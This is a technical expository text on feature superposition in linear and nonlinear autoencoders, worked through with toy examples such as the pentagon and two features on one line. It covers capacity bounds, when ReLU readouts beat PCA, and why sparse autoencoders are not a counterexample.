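In all these equally good solutions, the diagonal entries of P add up to m, because the trace of an orthogonal projection equals its rank. With tied weights, this sum is also the sum of the squared lengths of the arrows, as Prieto and colleagues point out. Two dedicated features contribute 1 each and the five features of the shrunken pentagon contribute 2/5 each, so both arrangements total 2.

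When variances are equal, feature i's share, P_ii, is the fraction of its variance that its readout explains (R²). The shrunken pentagon explains 40% of each feature's variance. It represents all five features in the sense that each has a nonzero arrow, but it recovers none of them well.

The budget also limits how many features can meet a given accuracy. For uncorrelated features with any variances, the R² values of the best linear readouts sum to at most m, because rescaling each feature to a variance of 1 does not change its R², and the best readouts then form an orthogonal projection. If every feature must have an R² of at least 1 − ε, there can be at most m/(1 − ε) features. With 20 dimensions and a required R² of 0.9, the limit is 22.

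A network can reach that limit. It can store 22 features of equal variance in 20 dimensions with an R² of 0.91 each, and all 22 count as superposed under the definition of Prieto and colleagues with a tolerance of 10%. The total error is the same as if the network had kept 20 features perfectly and dropped two. With a tolerance of 1%, only 20 features fit. A lenient tolerance can therefore make a linear network count as superposing slightly more features than it has dimensions, but it cannot produce the several features per dimension that interest interpretability researchers.

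Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study the same budget for encoders in general. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

and interpret it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature uses. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality. It does not change when all the arrows grow or shrink together, so each feature of the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5 at any size. When P is a projection, C_i equals P_ii.

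Scherlis and colleagues prove that capacities never sum to more than m, and that every way of dividing m into shares between 0 and 1 is possible. To prove the second result, they rotate two columns of an orthogonal matrix into each other, which moves squared length smoothly from one to the other without changing the total. For five features with equal s_i in two dimensions, shares of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are therefore as good as 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

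How a network divides its capacity among features depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. In a linear network the benefit is constant, so each extra hundredth of a dimension for feature i lowers the loss by s_i/100, whether the feature has almost no capacity or almost a full dimension. The network therefore minimizes the loss by giving a full dimension to each feature in descending order of s_i until the capacity runs out. Features can share a dimension without raising the loss only if their s_i are equal.

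The nonlinear toy model of Scherlis and colleagues squares its hidden values to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Its returns, unlike the linear network's, depend on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, returns diminish and the best solution can divide a dimension among several features. When kurtosis is exactly 3, returns are constant, and any full division of the budget is optimal if the features are equally important. A linear network with equal s_i also has constant returns and many optimal divisions, whatever the kurtosis of its features.

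### Why the encoder alone is not enough

In the three-feature example, a separate decoder could cancel the overlap between two arrows. It can also do this when features are uncorrelated and the best P is unique. Suppose a network writes the two features it keeps along (1, 0) and (3, 1), which are 18 degrees apart. The decoder reads feature 2 from the second coordinate and gets feature 1 by subtracting three times the second coordinate from the first, so both estimates are exact.

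The measure of sharing that Elhage and colleagues use would be misleading here. Its value for feature 1 would be 9, and they read any value of 1 or more as a sign that other features can activate feature 1's direction as strongly as feature 1 does. Other features can do that here, but they can't affect the readout of feature 1 as strongly, because the decoder does not read feature 1 along that direction. The measure suits their tied models but not networks with a separate decoder.

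Elhage and colleagues also give a definition that fits this example better: a linear representation exhibits superposition if W^T W is not invertible. The definition is useful only if W is restricted to the features that the network represents. With all n features included, W^T W is an n × n matrix of rank m, which is never invertible when m < n, so every bottleneck would count as superposition. The two arrows above give a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 10), whose determinant is 1, so it is invertible and a linear decoder can undo the overlap. The five arrows of the pentagon give a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2, which is not invertible, so no linear decoder can undo their overlap.

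The dropped features are easier to recognise because their arrows have length zero when the best P is unique. In that case, P's columns for those features are zero, and a decoder with independent columns can produce a zero column only from a zero-length arrow. The encoder therefore has exactly m nonzero arrows, with or without tied weights.

Arrows that nearly coincide do increase the reconstruction error if the bottleneck is noisy. Shi and colleagues account for this noise with a separate loss term that grows with the squared size of the decoder's weights. In the example, the decoder recovers feature 1 with the weights 1 and −3, so independent noise in the two coordinates adds ten times as much squared error to the estimate as it would with perpendicular arrows of length one.

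## Why a linear readout cannot filter interference

### The coefficients are the same on every input

A separate decoder can read feature i along any direction r in the bottleneck, not only along w_i. Leaving out the constant, the readout is

r · h = (r · w_1)x_1 + (r · w_2)x_2 + … + (r · w_n)x_n.

Each coefficient is the dot product of two vectors that are fixed after training, so it is the same for every input. If feature 2 adds 0.31 times its value to the estimate of feature 1, it does so whether or not feature 1 is present. The decoder can remove this contribution only by making r perpendicular to w_2.

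A linear readout of one feature avoids interference only if it is perpendicular to the directions of all the other features. In a plane, a separate decoder can achieve this for two features even if their directions are not perpendicular to each other. If a third feature points in a new direction, the readout of feature 1 has to be perpendicular to two different directions in the plane, and only the zero vector is. In m dimensions, a nonzero readout can be perpendicular to at most m − 1 independent directions, so no linear decoder can read more than m features without interference.

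Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculate how much interference must remain. They compare it with the gain, which is the coefficient r · w_i that a readout gives to its own feature. If every feature has a nonzero gain, at least one readout gives some other feature a coefficient of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

times its own gain, in absolute value. This limit is 0.19 for 80 features in 20 dimensions, 0.61 for five features in two dimensions and 1 for two features in one dimension. It applies to every linear decoder, with or without tied weights.

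A decoder could avoid the limit by changing r for each input so that it was always perpendicular to whichever other features were active. But a map whose coefficients depend on the input is not linear. A ReLU is a simple example of such a map. It keeps the coefficients when the readout plus its bias is positive and sets them all to zero otherwise.

### Scaling treats signal and interference alike

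Interference is often smaller than the wanted contribution, but scaling down the readout cannot remove it, because scaling shrinks both by the same factor. In the pentagon with arrows of length one, the readout of feature 1 is 1 when only feature 1 is active and 0.31 when only a neighbouring feature is. Dividing the readout by ten reduces the error from 0.31 to 0.031, but also reduces the correct value from 1 to 0.1.

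Rescaling the bottleneck vector also multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, as Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. RMSNorm, a common step in language models that rescales a vector to a fixed length, does the same.

Small off-diagonal entries in P can therefore be misleading. Borobia and colleagues give an example with three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a decoder that multiplies the three readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest interference coefficient is only 1/20, a tenth of the limit of 1/2 for this case, but the decoder has shrunk the gains too. Rescaling each readout to a gain of 1 brings the largest coefficient to exactly 1/2.

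Adding a constant doesn't solve the problem. In the pentagon, a filter for feature 1 has to turn readouts of 0, 0.31 and 1 into 0, 0 and 1, and no straight line passes through all three points. The line that maps 0.31 and 1 correctly multiplies the readout by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45. It turns 0 into −0.45, so the estimate is wrong on inputs with no active features. When one of the more distant features is active, it turns −0.81 into −1.62.

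A ReLU applied to these results sets both negative values to zero, which makes all the estimates correct. This is the same filtering as before plus a rescaling. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the rescaling to bring the remaining value back to about 1. A linear network can do every step except the ReLU. With tied weights, the rescaling means making the pentagon's arrows 1.20 long. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of adjustment in their trained pentagons, where the biases were slightly negative and the lengths of the arrows compensated for them.

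### Sparsity leaves no trace in the loss

A linear network's average squared error depends on the data only through the means and covariances, so how often a feature is exactly zero affects the error only by changing them.

A feature that is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest has mean 0.05 and variance 0.0475. A normally distributed feature with the same mean and variance is almost never exactly zero. If a linear network drops the sparse feature and always outputs 0.05 instead, the squared error is 0.0025 when the feature is 0 and 0.9025 when it is 1. The errors for the normal feature are spread more evenly, but the average squared error is 0.0475 in both cases.

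The same holds for every other choice of weights. Superposition is attractive with sparse data because features are rarely active at the same time, but it does not lower a linear network's loss.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues combine these points in an example that can be worked out by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The encoder maps feature 1 to +1 and feature 2 to −1 on a single line, so h = x_1 − x_2.

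A tied linear decoder estimates feature 1 as h + b_1 and feature 2 as −h + b_2. The error on feature 1 is x_1 − (x_1 − x_2 + b_1) = x_2 − b_1. The network reproduces feature 1 at full strength, so the error comes entirely from feature 2. The best b_1 is the mean of feature 2, p, which leaves a loss equal to the variance of feature 2, p(1 − p). By symmetry, the loss on feature 2 is the same, so linear superposition has a total loss of 2p(1 − p). Keeping feature 1 and replacing feature 2 with its mean has a loss of only p(1 − p).

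With a ReLU and no bias, the estimates are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The next table compares the two kinds of superposition at p = 0.05.

| Features 1 and 2 | Probability | h | Linear estimates | Squared error, linear | ReLU estimates | Squared error, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.005 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1.05, −0.95 | 0.905 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | −0.95, 1.05 | 0.905 | 0, 1 | 0 |
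| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.805 | 0, 0 | 2 |

About 90% of the linear network's loss comes from the two middle rows, where one feature is active and the other is not. The ReLU network makes no error there. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is the same as when neither is active. Both are active with probability p², and the loss is then 2, so the average loss is 2p².

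| Method | Loss | Loss at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, linear readout | 2p(1 − p) | 0.095 |
| One feature kept, the other replaced with its mean | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Superposition, ReLU and no bias | 2p² | 0.005 |

ReLU superposition has a lower loss than dropping a feature when 2p² < p(1 − p), or p < 1/3. Shi and colleagues give a threshold of 1/2 because they estimate the dropped feature as 0, which gives a loss of p. They note that predicting the mean does better.

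The threshold of 1/3 also assumes that there is no bias. When h = 0, either both features are absent or both are present, and the best estimate of each is the probability that both are present, p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). A ReLU network can output this number by using it as the bias and shortening the arrows slightly, so that a single active feature still comes out as 1. Superposition then does better than dropping a feature at every p below 1/2, and the two tie at 1/2. At p = 0.05 the bias is only about 0.003, so adding it improves the result very little.

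The features in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues vary in strength, which reduces the loss when two are active at once. In that case, the ReLU network without a bias outputs the difference between the two values for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one, so both errors equal the weaker value. If each feature is active with probability p and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average loss is p²/3, compared with p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a feature. Superposition therefore has the lower loss when p is below 4/7.

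### Why coincidences decide the matter

For a linear readout, sparsity doesn't affect whether to add feature 2. Adding it lowers the loss by p(1 − p), but the resulting interference raises the loss by 2p(1 − p), which is twice as much at every p.

With a ReLU, the benefit is still about p when p is small, but the loss from interference is 2p². The benefit is 9.5 times the loss at p = 0.05 and 99.5 times the loss at p = 0.005. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains the difference between the linear and ReLU cases by separating two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the network must read the other as inactive. Its probability is proportional to p, as is the benefit of representing a feature. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, with a probability proportional to p². A nonlinear function can remove much of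 the alternating interference, so simultaneous interference determines whether superposition is worthwhile, whereas a linear readout incurs loss from both.

Elhage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by grouping the loss by the number of active features. As features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature make up most of the average. When only one feature is active, a ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so arrows that point away from each other add no loss on those inputs.

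Whether superposition helps also depends on how important the features are. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I ≤ 1. In the example with binary features, no bias and a ReLU, the loss is (1 + I)p² with superposition and Ip(1 − p) if feature 2 is dropped. Superposition has the lower loss when p is below I/(1 + 2I), which is 1/3 for equally important features and about 0.083 when I = 0.1. A less important feature must be rarer to be worth adding because it also interferes with the more important one. In a linear network, the losses are (1 + I)p(1 − p) and Ip(1 − p), so dropping feature 2 is better at every p between 0 and 1.

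Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training ten ReLU models at each combination of sparsity and the second feature's importance, which ranged from 0.1 to 10. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, storing both in superposition, and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

The same reasoning extends to larger networks. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) start from a ReLU network that represents m features without overlap and add one more, pointing opposite to an existing feature. For small p, the gain is of order p and the added loss is of order p², so the original network can't be optimal. They also trained ReLU models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Even the narrow models, which left some features out, represented more features than they had dimensions.

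In narrow models, where the dropped features account for most of the loss, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the average number of active features. In models wide enough to represent every feature, it grew roughly in proportion to the square of that number. These two rates correspond to p and p² in the two-feature example.

Normally distributed data can test this explanation. If two independent normal features with the same mean and variance as at p = 0.05 replace the binary ones, the linear network's losses stay at 0.095 and 0.0475. The loss from ReLU superposition rises from 0.005 to about 0.075, which is more than the 0.0475 from dropping a feature with a linear network. The covariance has not changed, but both features are now nonzero on almost every input, so there are few inputs on which the ReLU can remove interference without error.

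A nonlinear decoder cannot undo every collision. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, the salmon pink never occurs and the point can only represent the dark red.

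How much coincidences matter also depends on averaging the squared error over inputs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if the error must be small on every sparse input, adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store.

### Would a better linear decoder help?

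The calculation for linear superposition used tied weights, which gave each feature a gain of 1. A separate decoder could instead use the least-squares readout, which has the lowest average squared error for a given encoder.

In the two-feature example, there is only one number to choose for each feature. If the decoder multiplies h by a gain g, the estimate of feature 1 is gx_1 − gx_2 plus a constant. With the best constant, the loss on that feature is

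p(1 − p)[(1 − g)² + g²].

The first term in the square brackets comes from shrinking the signal and the second from interference. Their sum is lowest at g = 1/2, so the least-squares decoder halves the readout. At p = 0.05, an input with only feature 1 active gives estimates of 0.55 for feature 1 and −0.45 for feature 2. The decoder has shrunk both the signal and the false reading by about half.

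The better decoder lowers the loss from superposition to p(1 − p)/2 on each feature and p(1 − p) in total, which only matches the loss from dropping one feature. Setting g to 0, which ignores the bottleneck, gives a loss of 2p(1 − p), the same as a gain of 1.

The same is true of any number n of uncorrelated features with variance 1, because the least-squares decoder makes P an orthogonal projection. The total loss is then n − m for any encoder of rank m, including one that keeps just m features. Borobia and colleagues show that, for a feature with a nonzero arrow, the best readout with a gain of 1 still picks up interference with variance 1/P_ii − 1. In the pentagon, P_ii is 2/5 for every feature, so this variance is 1.5, the same as for the tied readout. Changing the readout's direction therefore doesn't help there, and the least-squares decoder improves on the tied readout only by reducing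 the gain to 2/5.

When features have different variances, superposition with a least-squares decoder usually has a higher loss than keeping the highest-variance features and dropping the rest. Suppose feature 1 is active on 10% of inputs and feature 2 on 5%, with the same directions of +1 and −1. Their variances are 0.09 and 0.0475. The least-squares decoder has a loss of 0.062, whereas keeping only feature 1 gives a loss of 0.0475. A ReLU decoder without a bias, using the same directions, has a loss of 0.01.

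Researchers who look for features in trained networks often use a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to predict a chosen feature from a layer's activations. In the example with two equally common features, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear probe has an R² of 1/2 for each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A low score on a linear probe therefore does not prove that a feature is missing from the layer.

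## The nonlinearity has to come after the readout

In the two-feature example, the ReLU acted on the readouts. If a network instead applies a nonlinear function earlier, in the encoder or the bottleneck, and keeps the decoder linear, it cannot achieve a lower squared error than projection onto the principal subspace, however elaborate the encoder is.

### A bound for every encoder

Let the encoder f be any function that turns an input x of n numbers into m numbers, such as a deep network or a table with a separate code for every possible input. The decoder multiplies f(x) by an n × m matrix D and adds a constant vector c. Every output Df(x) + c then lies in the same flat space of at most m dimensions, which is a line if m = 1 and a plane if m = 2. The squared error on an input is at least the squared distance from that input to the flat space.

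An encoder made of a matrix and a constant reaches this distance on every input, because orthogonal projection finds the nearest point. For a given decoder, no nonlinear encoder can do better on even a single input. The proof for linear networks already found the lowest possible average of these squared distances, so

average of ‖x − Df(x) − c‖² ≥ λ_{m+1} + λ_{m+2} + … + λ_n.

A network reaches this bound only if it outputs the nearest point for almost every input. If the columns of D are independent, only one code produces that point, and the code is a linear function of x plus a constant. The best encoder for a linear decoder therefore behaves linearly on the data, even if its architecture allows nonlinear functions.

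The fixed budget of m for the R² values of linear readouts therefore also holds for uncorrelated features whatever function produced the bottleneck vector.

This limit comes from the linear decoder and holds even when the code keeps all the information in the input. Suppose an encoder gives the four combinations of two binary features, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each code identifies its input exactly, but a linear decoder maps the codes to points on a line, and no line passes through more than two corners of a square. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the loss is at least 0.0475, the same as from dropping one feature.

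A ReLU after the readout bends the line of possible outputs. With the encoder h = x_1 − x_2 and no bias, the tied readouts (h, −h) lie on a diagonal line that passes through only one of the four corners. The ReLU turns them into (h, 0) when h is positive and (0, −h) when h is negative, so the outputs form an L along the two axes. This L passes through every corner except (1, 1), the rarest combination.

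### Networks that bypass their hidden nonlinearity

Bourlard and Kamp's 1988 result on hidden units was an early form of this argument. Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck objected to it in *Nonlinear Autoencoding is not Equivalent to PCA*, calling the equivalence a common misperception. They argued that networks with nonlinear hidden units behave differently from PCA and can do better at extracting latent variables and at classification.

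Both positions can be right. The bound is on the average squared error over the data, and two encoders with similar average errors can still separate classes differently or make different errors on unusual inputs, which barely affect the average.

If squared error is the only goal, a network does best to make its hidden nonlinearity act like a linear function. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives x_1 − x_2, where both features are between 0 and 1. This difference lies between −1 and 1, so adding a bias of 1 makes it nonnegative on every input, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The decoder's constant can remove the bias's effect.

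Elhage and colleagues observed this when they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model and kept the one at the output. If the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive and moved the neurons into their linear range. Without biases, a network with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many of them. Elhage and colleagues considered this a significant weakness of the model, since the hidden ReLU only limited how the network could encode its input. They then studied computing absolute values, a task that needs the hidden ReLU.

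A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, is nearly linear around zero, though never exactly linear over a range of inputs. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) uses a sigmoid that is within 0.2% of a straight line for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. A network can therefore approach the PCA error by shrinking its encoder weights and enlarging its decoder weights to compensate.

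Refinetti and Goldt found that training does this. They studied networks with a nonlinear hidden layer and a linear decoder, using normally distributed data with a few directions of very high variance. In a network with three hidden units and 1,000 inputs, the error fell in steps. The plateaus between the steps matched the errors of PCA with increasing numbers of components.

After the weights had aligned with the principal components, the encoder weights kept shrinking and the decoder weights kept growing, both as a power of training time with an exponent of about 1/6. This process has no natural end because, by the general bound, a sigmoid network can equal the PCA error only in the limit of infinitely small encoder weights.

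Tied weights make this adjustment impossible, because the decoder shrinks with the encoder. Sigmoid networks with tied weights did barely better than chance, even though tying the weights does not hurt a linear network's performance. ReLU networks needed both a separate decoder and trainable hidden biases to come close to the PCA error, and their biases became large and positive. Without trainable biases, they did about as well as a network with half as many hidden units, presumably because only half the units received positive inputs.

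The same behaviour appeared on 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Refinetti and Goldt predicted the error throughout training using only the images' covariance matrix, even though pixel values are far from normally distributed.

### Sparse data and a one-bit bottleneck

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses a hidden function with no linear range. Each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its input, +1 or −1, so shrinking the encoder weights does not change the output. The decoder is linear. The compression rate r is the number of hidden units divided by the number of features.

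Each feature in their sparse data is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follows a normal distribution with variance 1/p, which keeps the overall variance at 1 for every p. The features are also independent, so a linear decoder's loss is at least 1 − r per feature.

Kögler and colleagues proved that gradient descent ends at a loss of

1 − 2r/π

per feature, whatever the value of p. This is the loss for ordinary normal data with no sparsity, and the encoder also follows almost the same path during training. With half as many hidden units as features, the loss is 0.68, compared with a bound of 0.5. The difference comes from reducing each hidden value to one bit: the sign of a normal variable explains only 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance.

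The theorem applies to one training procedure in the limit of many features and hidden units, with r fixed below 1. The encoder starts with random weights. At each step, the procedure computes the best decoder for the current encoder, takes a small gradient step on the encoder with a little added noise, and rescales the encoder's rows to length one. The theorem does not rule out a better one-bit encoder that this procedure fails to find, but by the general bound, no such encoder can have a loss below 1 − r.

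A nonlinear encoder can make the loss depend on more than the covariance. In another experiment, each feature was zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise ±1/√p. When p was below 2/π, training again ended at the loss for normal data. Above that threshold, each hidden unit stored the sign of one feature, and the loss fell to 1 − rp. With as many hidden units as features and p = 0.8, the loss first settled near 0.36 and later dropped to 0.2. The loss improved because dense features have nearly constant size, so reducing them to a sign loses little. Sparser features did not help, and the loss remained above 1 − r.

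Kögler and colleagues then applied a nonlinear function, α_1 y + α_2 tanh(α_3 y), to each output y of the linear decoder. Here tanh is an S-shaped function, and training sets the three constants. This brought the loss on the sparse normal data below 1 − 2r/π. With the best possible output function, the loss is lower at every p between 0 and 1.

The reason is visible in their formula for the readouts. When the encoder's rows are random perpendicular directions and the decoder is its transpose, each readout in a large network behaves like

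y = μx_i + σg, with μ = r√(2/π) and σ² = r(1 − 2r/π),

where g is a standard normal variable. The first term is the signal, and the second contains the interference and the error from rounding to one bit. The best output function replaces each readout with the average value of x_i among all inputs that produce that readout. For normal features, this average is proportional to y, so a linear decoder is already the best choice. For sparse features, small readouts come mostly from inactive features, so the best function pushes them towards zero and shrinks large ones much less.

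The gain can be large. Suppose r = 1/2 and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. The readout is then about 0.40x_i + 0.58g, and active features have a standard deviation of 10, so most of them stand out from the noise. An output function that replaces readouts between −2.13 and 2.13 with zero and multiplies the rest by 2.45 reduces the loss from 0.68 to about 0.06. The formula requires a continuous function, but replacing each jump with a steep ramp gives practically the same result. The one-bit network's loss is then far below 0.5, the lower bound for every linear decoder, even one with a bottleneck of unlimited precision.

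The results were similar for photographs. Kögler and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images of dogs, removed the correlations between pixels and set random pixels to zero. The loss with a linear decoder matched the prediction for Gaussian data. When they added the nonlinear output function, the loss was lower on the masked images than on the complete ones.

A more complex decoder with three layers, modelled on an iterative method for recovering signals, reduced the loss further, close to the lowest possible for a random encoder of this kind. An ordinary deep network used as the decoder did no better than the single output function. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training the network.

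### How much an output nonlinearity can gain

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculated how far an output nonlinearity can raise the limit. Their network has tied weights and no bias, and it raises each readout to an odd power k. Cubing, for example, leaves a readout of 1 unchanged but reduces one of 0.3 to 0.027. Each feature is active with probability p, and its values are distributed symmetrically around zero.

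Their upper bound again uses a linear decoder, but on a wider layer. With two bottleneck coordinates, the cube of a readout is a weighted sum of h_1³, h_1²h_2, h_1h_2² and h_2³, so a linear decoder given these four products could produce the same output. In general, the kth power of a readout is a weighted sum of at most m^k products of bottleneck coordinates, so the bound for linear decoders applies with m^k in place of m.

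With ten dimensions and k = 3, there are 1,000 such products, of which 220 are distinct. A linear network can reduce the loss by at most the variance of ten features, while the cubic network can reduce it by at most the variance of 220.

For very sparse data, a network can achieve a reduction of this order. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved that if m is large, n is greater than m^k and p is at most about 1/m^k, the best reduction in loss is within a constant factor of pm^k. Without superposition, or with a linear output, the reduction is at most a constant times pm. For denser data, their upper and lower bounds no longer match. If the active values are normally distributed, the reduction can't exceed a constant times m at any p, so the advantage of the power function disappears as p approaches 1.

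### When an output nonlinearity does not help

An output nonlinearity is necessary to beat the principal subspace, but it is not sufficient. For example, the ReLU output model of Elhage and colleagues did no better than the principal subspace when features were always active. Suppose two such features have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Storing them as opposite unit vectors on a line, with no bias, gives a loss of 1/3, while storing only one and outputting the other's mean gives 1/12.

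With a bias added, the superposed version can have readouts ½(x_1 − x_2) + ½ and ½(x_2 − x_1) + ½, and its loss falls to 1/12. But both readouts then always lie between 0 and 1, so the ReLU never changes them. The network is therefore linear, and sharing can at best match dropping a feature.

The output function also helps only when there is interference to filter. In Kögler and colleagues' experiment with features of fixed size, the network with an output function switched to storing one feature per hidden unit when p was above about 0.67. In that arrangement, the best output function gives a loss of 1 − rp, the same as a linear decoder.

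Even with sparse data, the width of the bottleneck affects how much the network gains. In the narrow ReLU models of Guo and colleagues, the features split into two groups, one with arrows of substantial length and one with arrows of almost zero length, although all the features had the same statistics. The width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For their 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, the required width is about 265 times a constant. In models far narrower than this, the loss is close to that of a network that represents nothing.

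When features are correlated, a model with a ReLU output can keep the arrangement that PCA finds. Prieto and colleagues trained one on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the model arranged the features in the circle given by the top principal components. With six or more, it stored them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference.

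### Why sparse autoencoders are not a counterexample

Sparse autoencoders seem to contradict the bound, because researchers use them to extract many more features than a layer has neurons, even though their decoders are usually linear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the typical encoder as one linear layer followed by a ReLU or a similar function, such as one that keeps only the largest few values.

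The bound doesn't restrict sparse autoencoders because their hidden layer is wider than their input. A layer of 512 neurons has only 512 principal components. If a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer has 4,000 hidden units, its decoder's columns can span the whole 512-dimensional space, and the sum of discarded eigenvalues is zero.

Suppose the input to a sparse autoencoder is always one of the pentagon's five arrows of length one, each equally likely. The total variance is 1 and the variance along any direction is 0.5, so PCA with one component leaves an error of 0.5. A sparse autoencoder with five hidden units can take the dot product of the input with each arrow, then apply the same rescaling, bias and ReLU as before. Only the unit for the input arrow is then active, with a value of 1, and the decoder returns that arrow. One active unit per input is enough for zero error because different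 inputs use different directions.

Without other constraints, an autoencoder with more hidden units than input dimensions can reconstruct its input trivially, and many different codes produce the same output. For example, the five arrows of the pentagon add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) both give the first arrow. Sparse autoencoders are therefore trained to use codes with few active units, which here selects the first code.

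A sparse autoencoder also applies its ReLU after reading out the features. Its input is a layer that is already compressed, which it rebuilds after the ReLU. Its encoder therefore does the job of the toy model's decoder, and Shi and colleagues class both as a linear map plus a constant, followed by a nonlinear function. Its linear decoder does the job of the toy model's encoder, writing each feature along its own direction.

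If the hidden layer were narrower than the input, the bound would apply again. A sparse autoencoder with 300 hidden units on a layer of 512 neurons could not have a lower squared error than PCA with 300 components, no matter which units it activated.

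## Correlated features and whether PCA is itself superposition

When features are correlated, the best linear network usually makes them share directions, as in the earlier example of two features with variance 2 and covariance 1. Prieto and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that this sharing is a form of superposition. If they are right, the claim that linear models never superpose features is too strong.

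### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions. Each feature's vector must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other vector in the set, and a single decoder, which can be any function, must recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. A feature in the set is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches this R² for it, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does. For example, two rare features stored as +1 and −1 on a line are in nonlinear superposition, because no linear decoder gets an R² above 1/2 for either.

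Neither condition depends on the number of dimensions, so a set with no more features than dimensions can meet both, as Shi and colleagues point out. For example, two features represented by arrows 18 degrees apart in a plane meet both conditions, since a linear decoder can recover each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore add a measure called the packing degree, the size of the largest set in superposition divided by the number of dimensions, m. A packing degree above 1 means that a decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions.

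### Interference that matches the signal

In a linear network with tied weights, the readout of feature i is ‖w_i‖² x_i plus interference, if we measure every feature from its mean. Let e_i be the error x_i − x'_i. Rearranging gives

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i − e_i.

This is true of every such network, including those where interference does not help. In the shrunken pentagon with uncorrelated features, the interference on a feature is uncorrelated with that feature, and e_i is large.

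Prieto and colleagues apply the identity to data whose covariance matrix has rank at most m. Such data vary only within the principal subspace, so projecting onto it changes nothing and every e_i is zero. Since ‖w_i‖² is the diagonal entry P_ii, the identity becomes

interference on feature i = (1 − P_ii) x_i.

The other features now supply exactly the part of x_i that its own arrow leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

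Interference can also partly help reconstruction. In the example with variance 2 and covariance 1, the readout of feature 1 is half of feature 1 plus half of feature 2. The best linear estimate of feature 2 from feature 1 is half of feature 1, so the feature 2 term restores about a quarter of feature 1's value and adds some noise. The R² is 0.75 for each feature.

### Three features recovered exactly from two dimensions

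Suppose x_1 and x_2 are independent with variance 1, and x_3 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2, which also has variance 1. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 2, 1 and 0, so a two-dimensional bottleneck loses nothing. The rows of the best projection P are (0.75, −0.25, 0.35), (−0.25, 0.75, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.35, 0.5). In the two-dimensional bottleneck, the arrows of features 1 and 2 are about 109 degrees apart, and the arrow of feature 3 lies midway between them.

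The table shows how the network rebuilds the input x_1 = 2, x_2 = 0, x_3 = 1.41.

| Readout | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

For every input, half of the estimate of feature 3 comes from feature 3 and half from the other two features. The contributions to feature 2, which is zero here, cancel without a ReLU.

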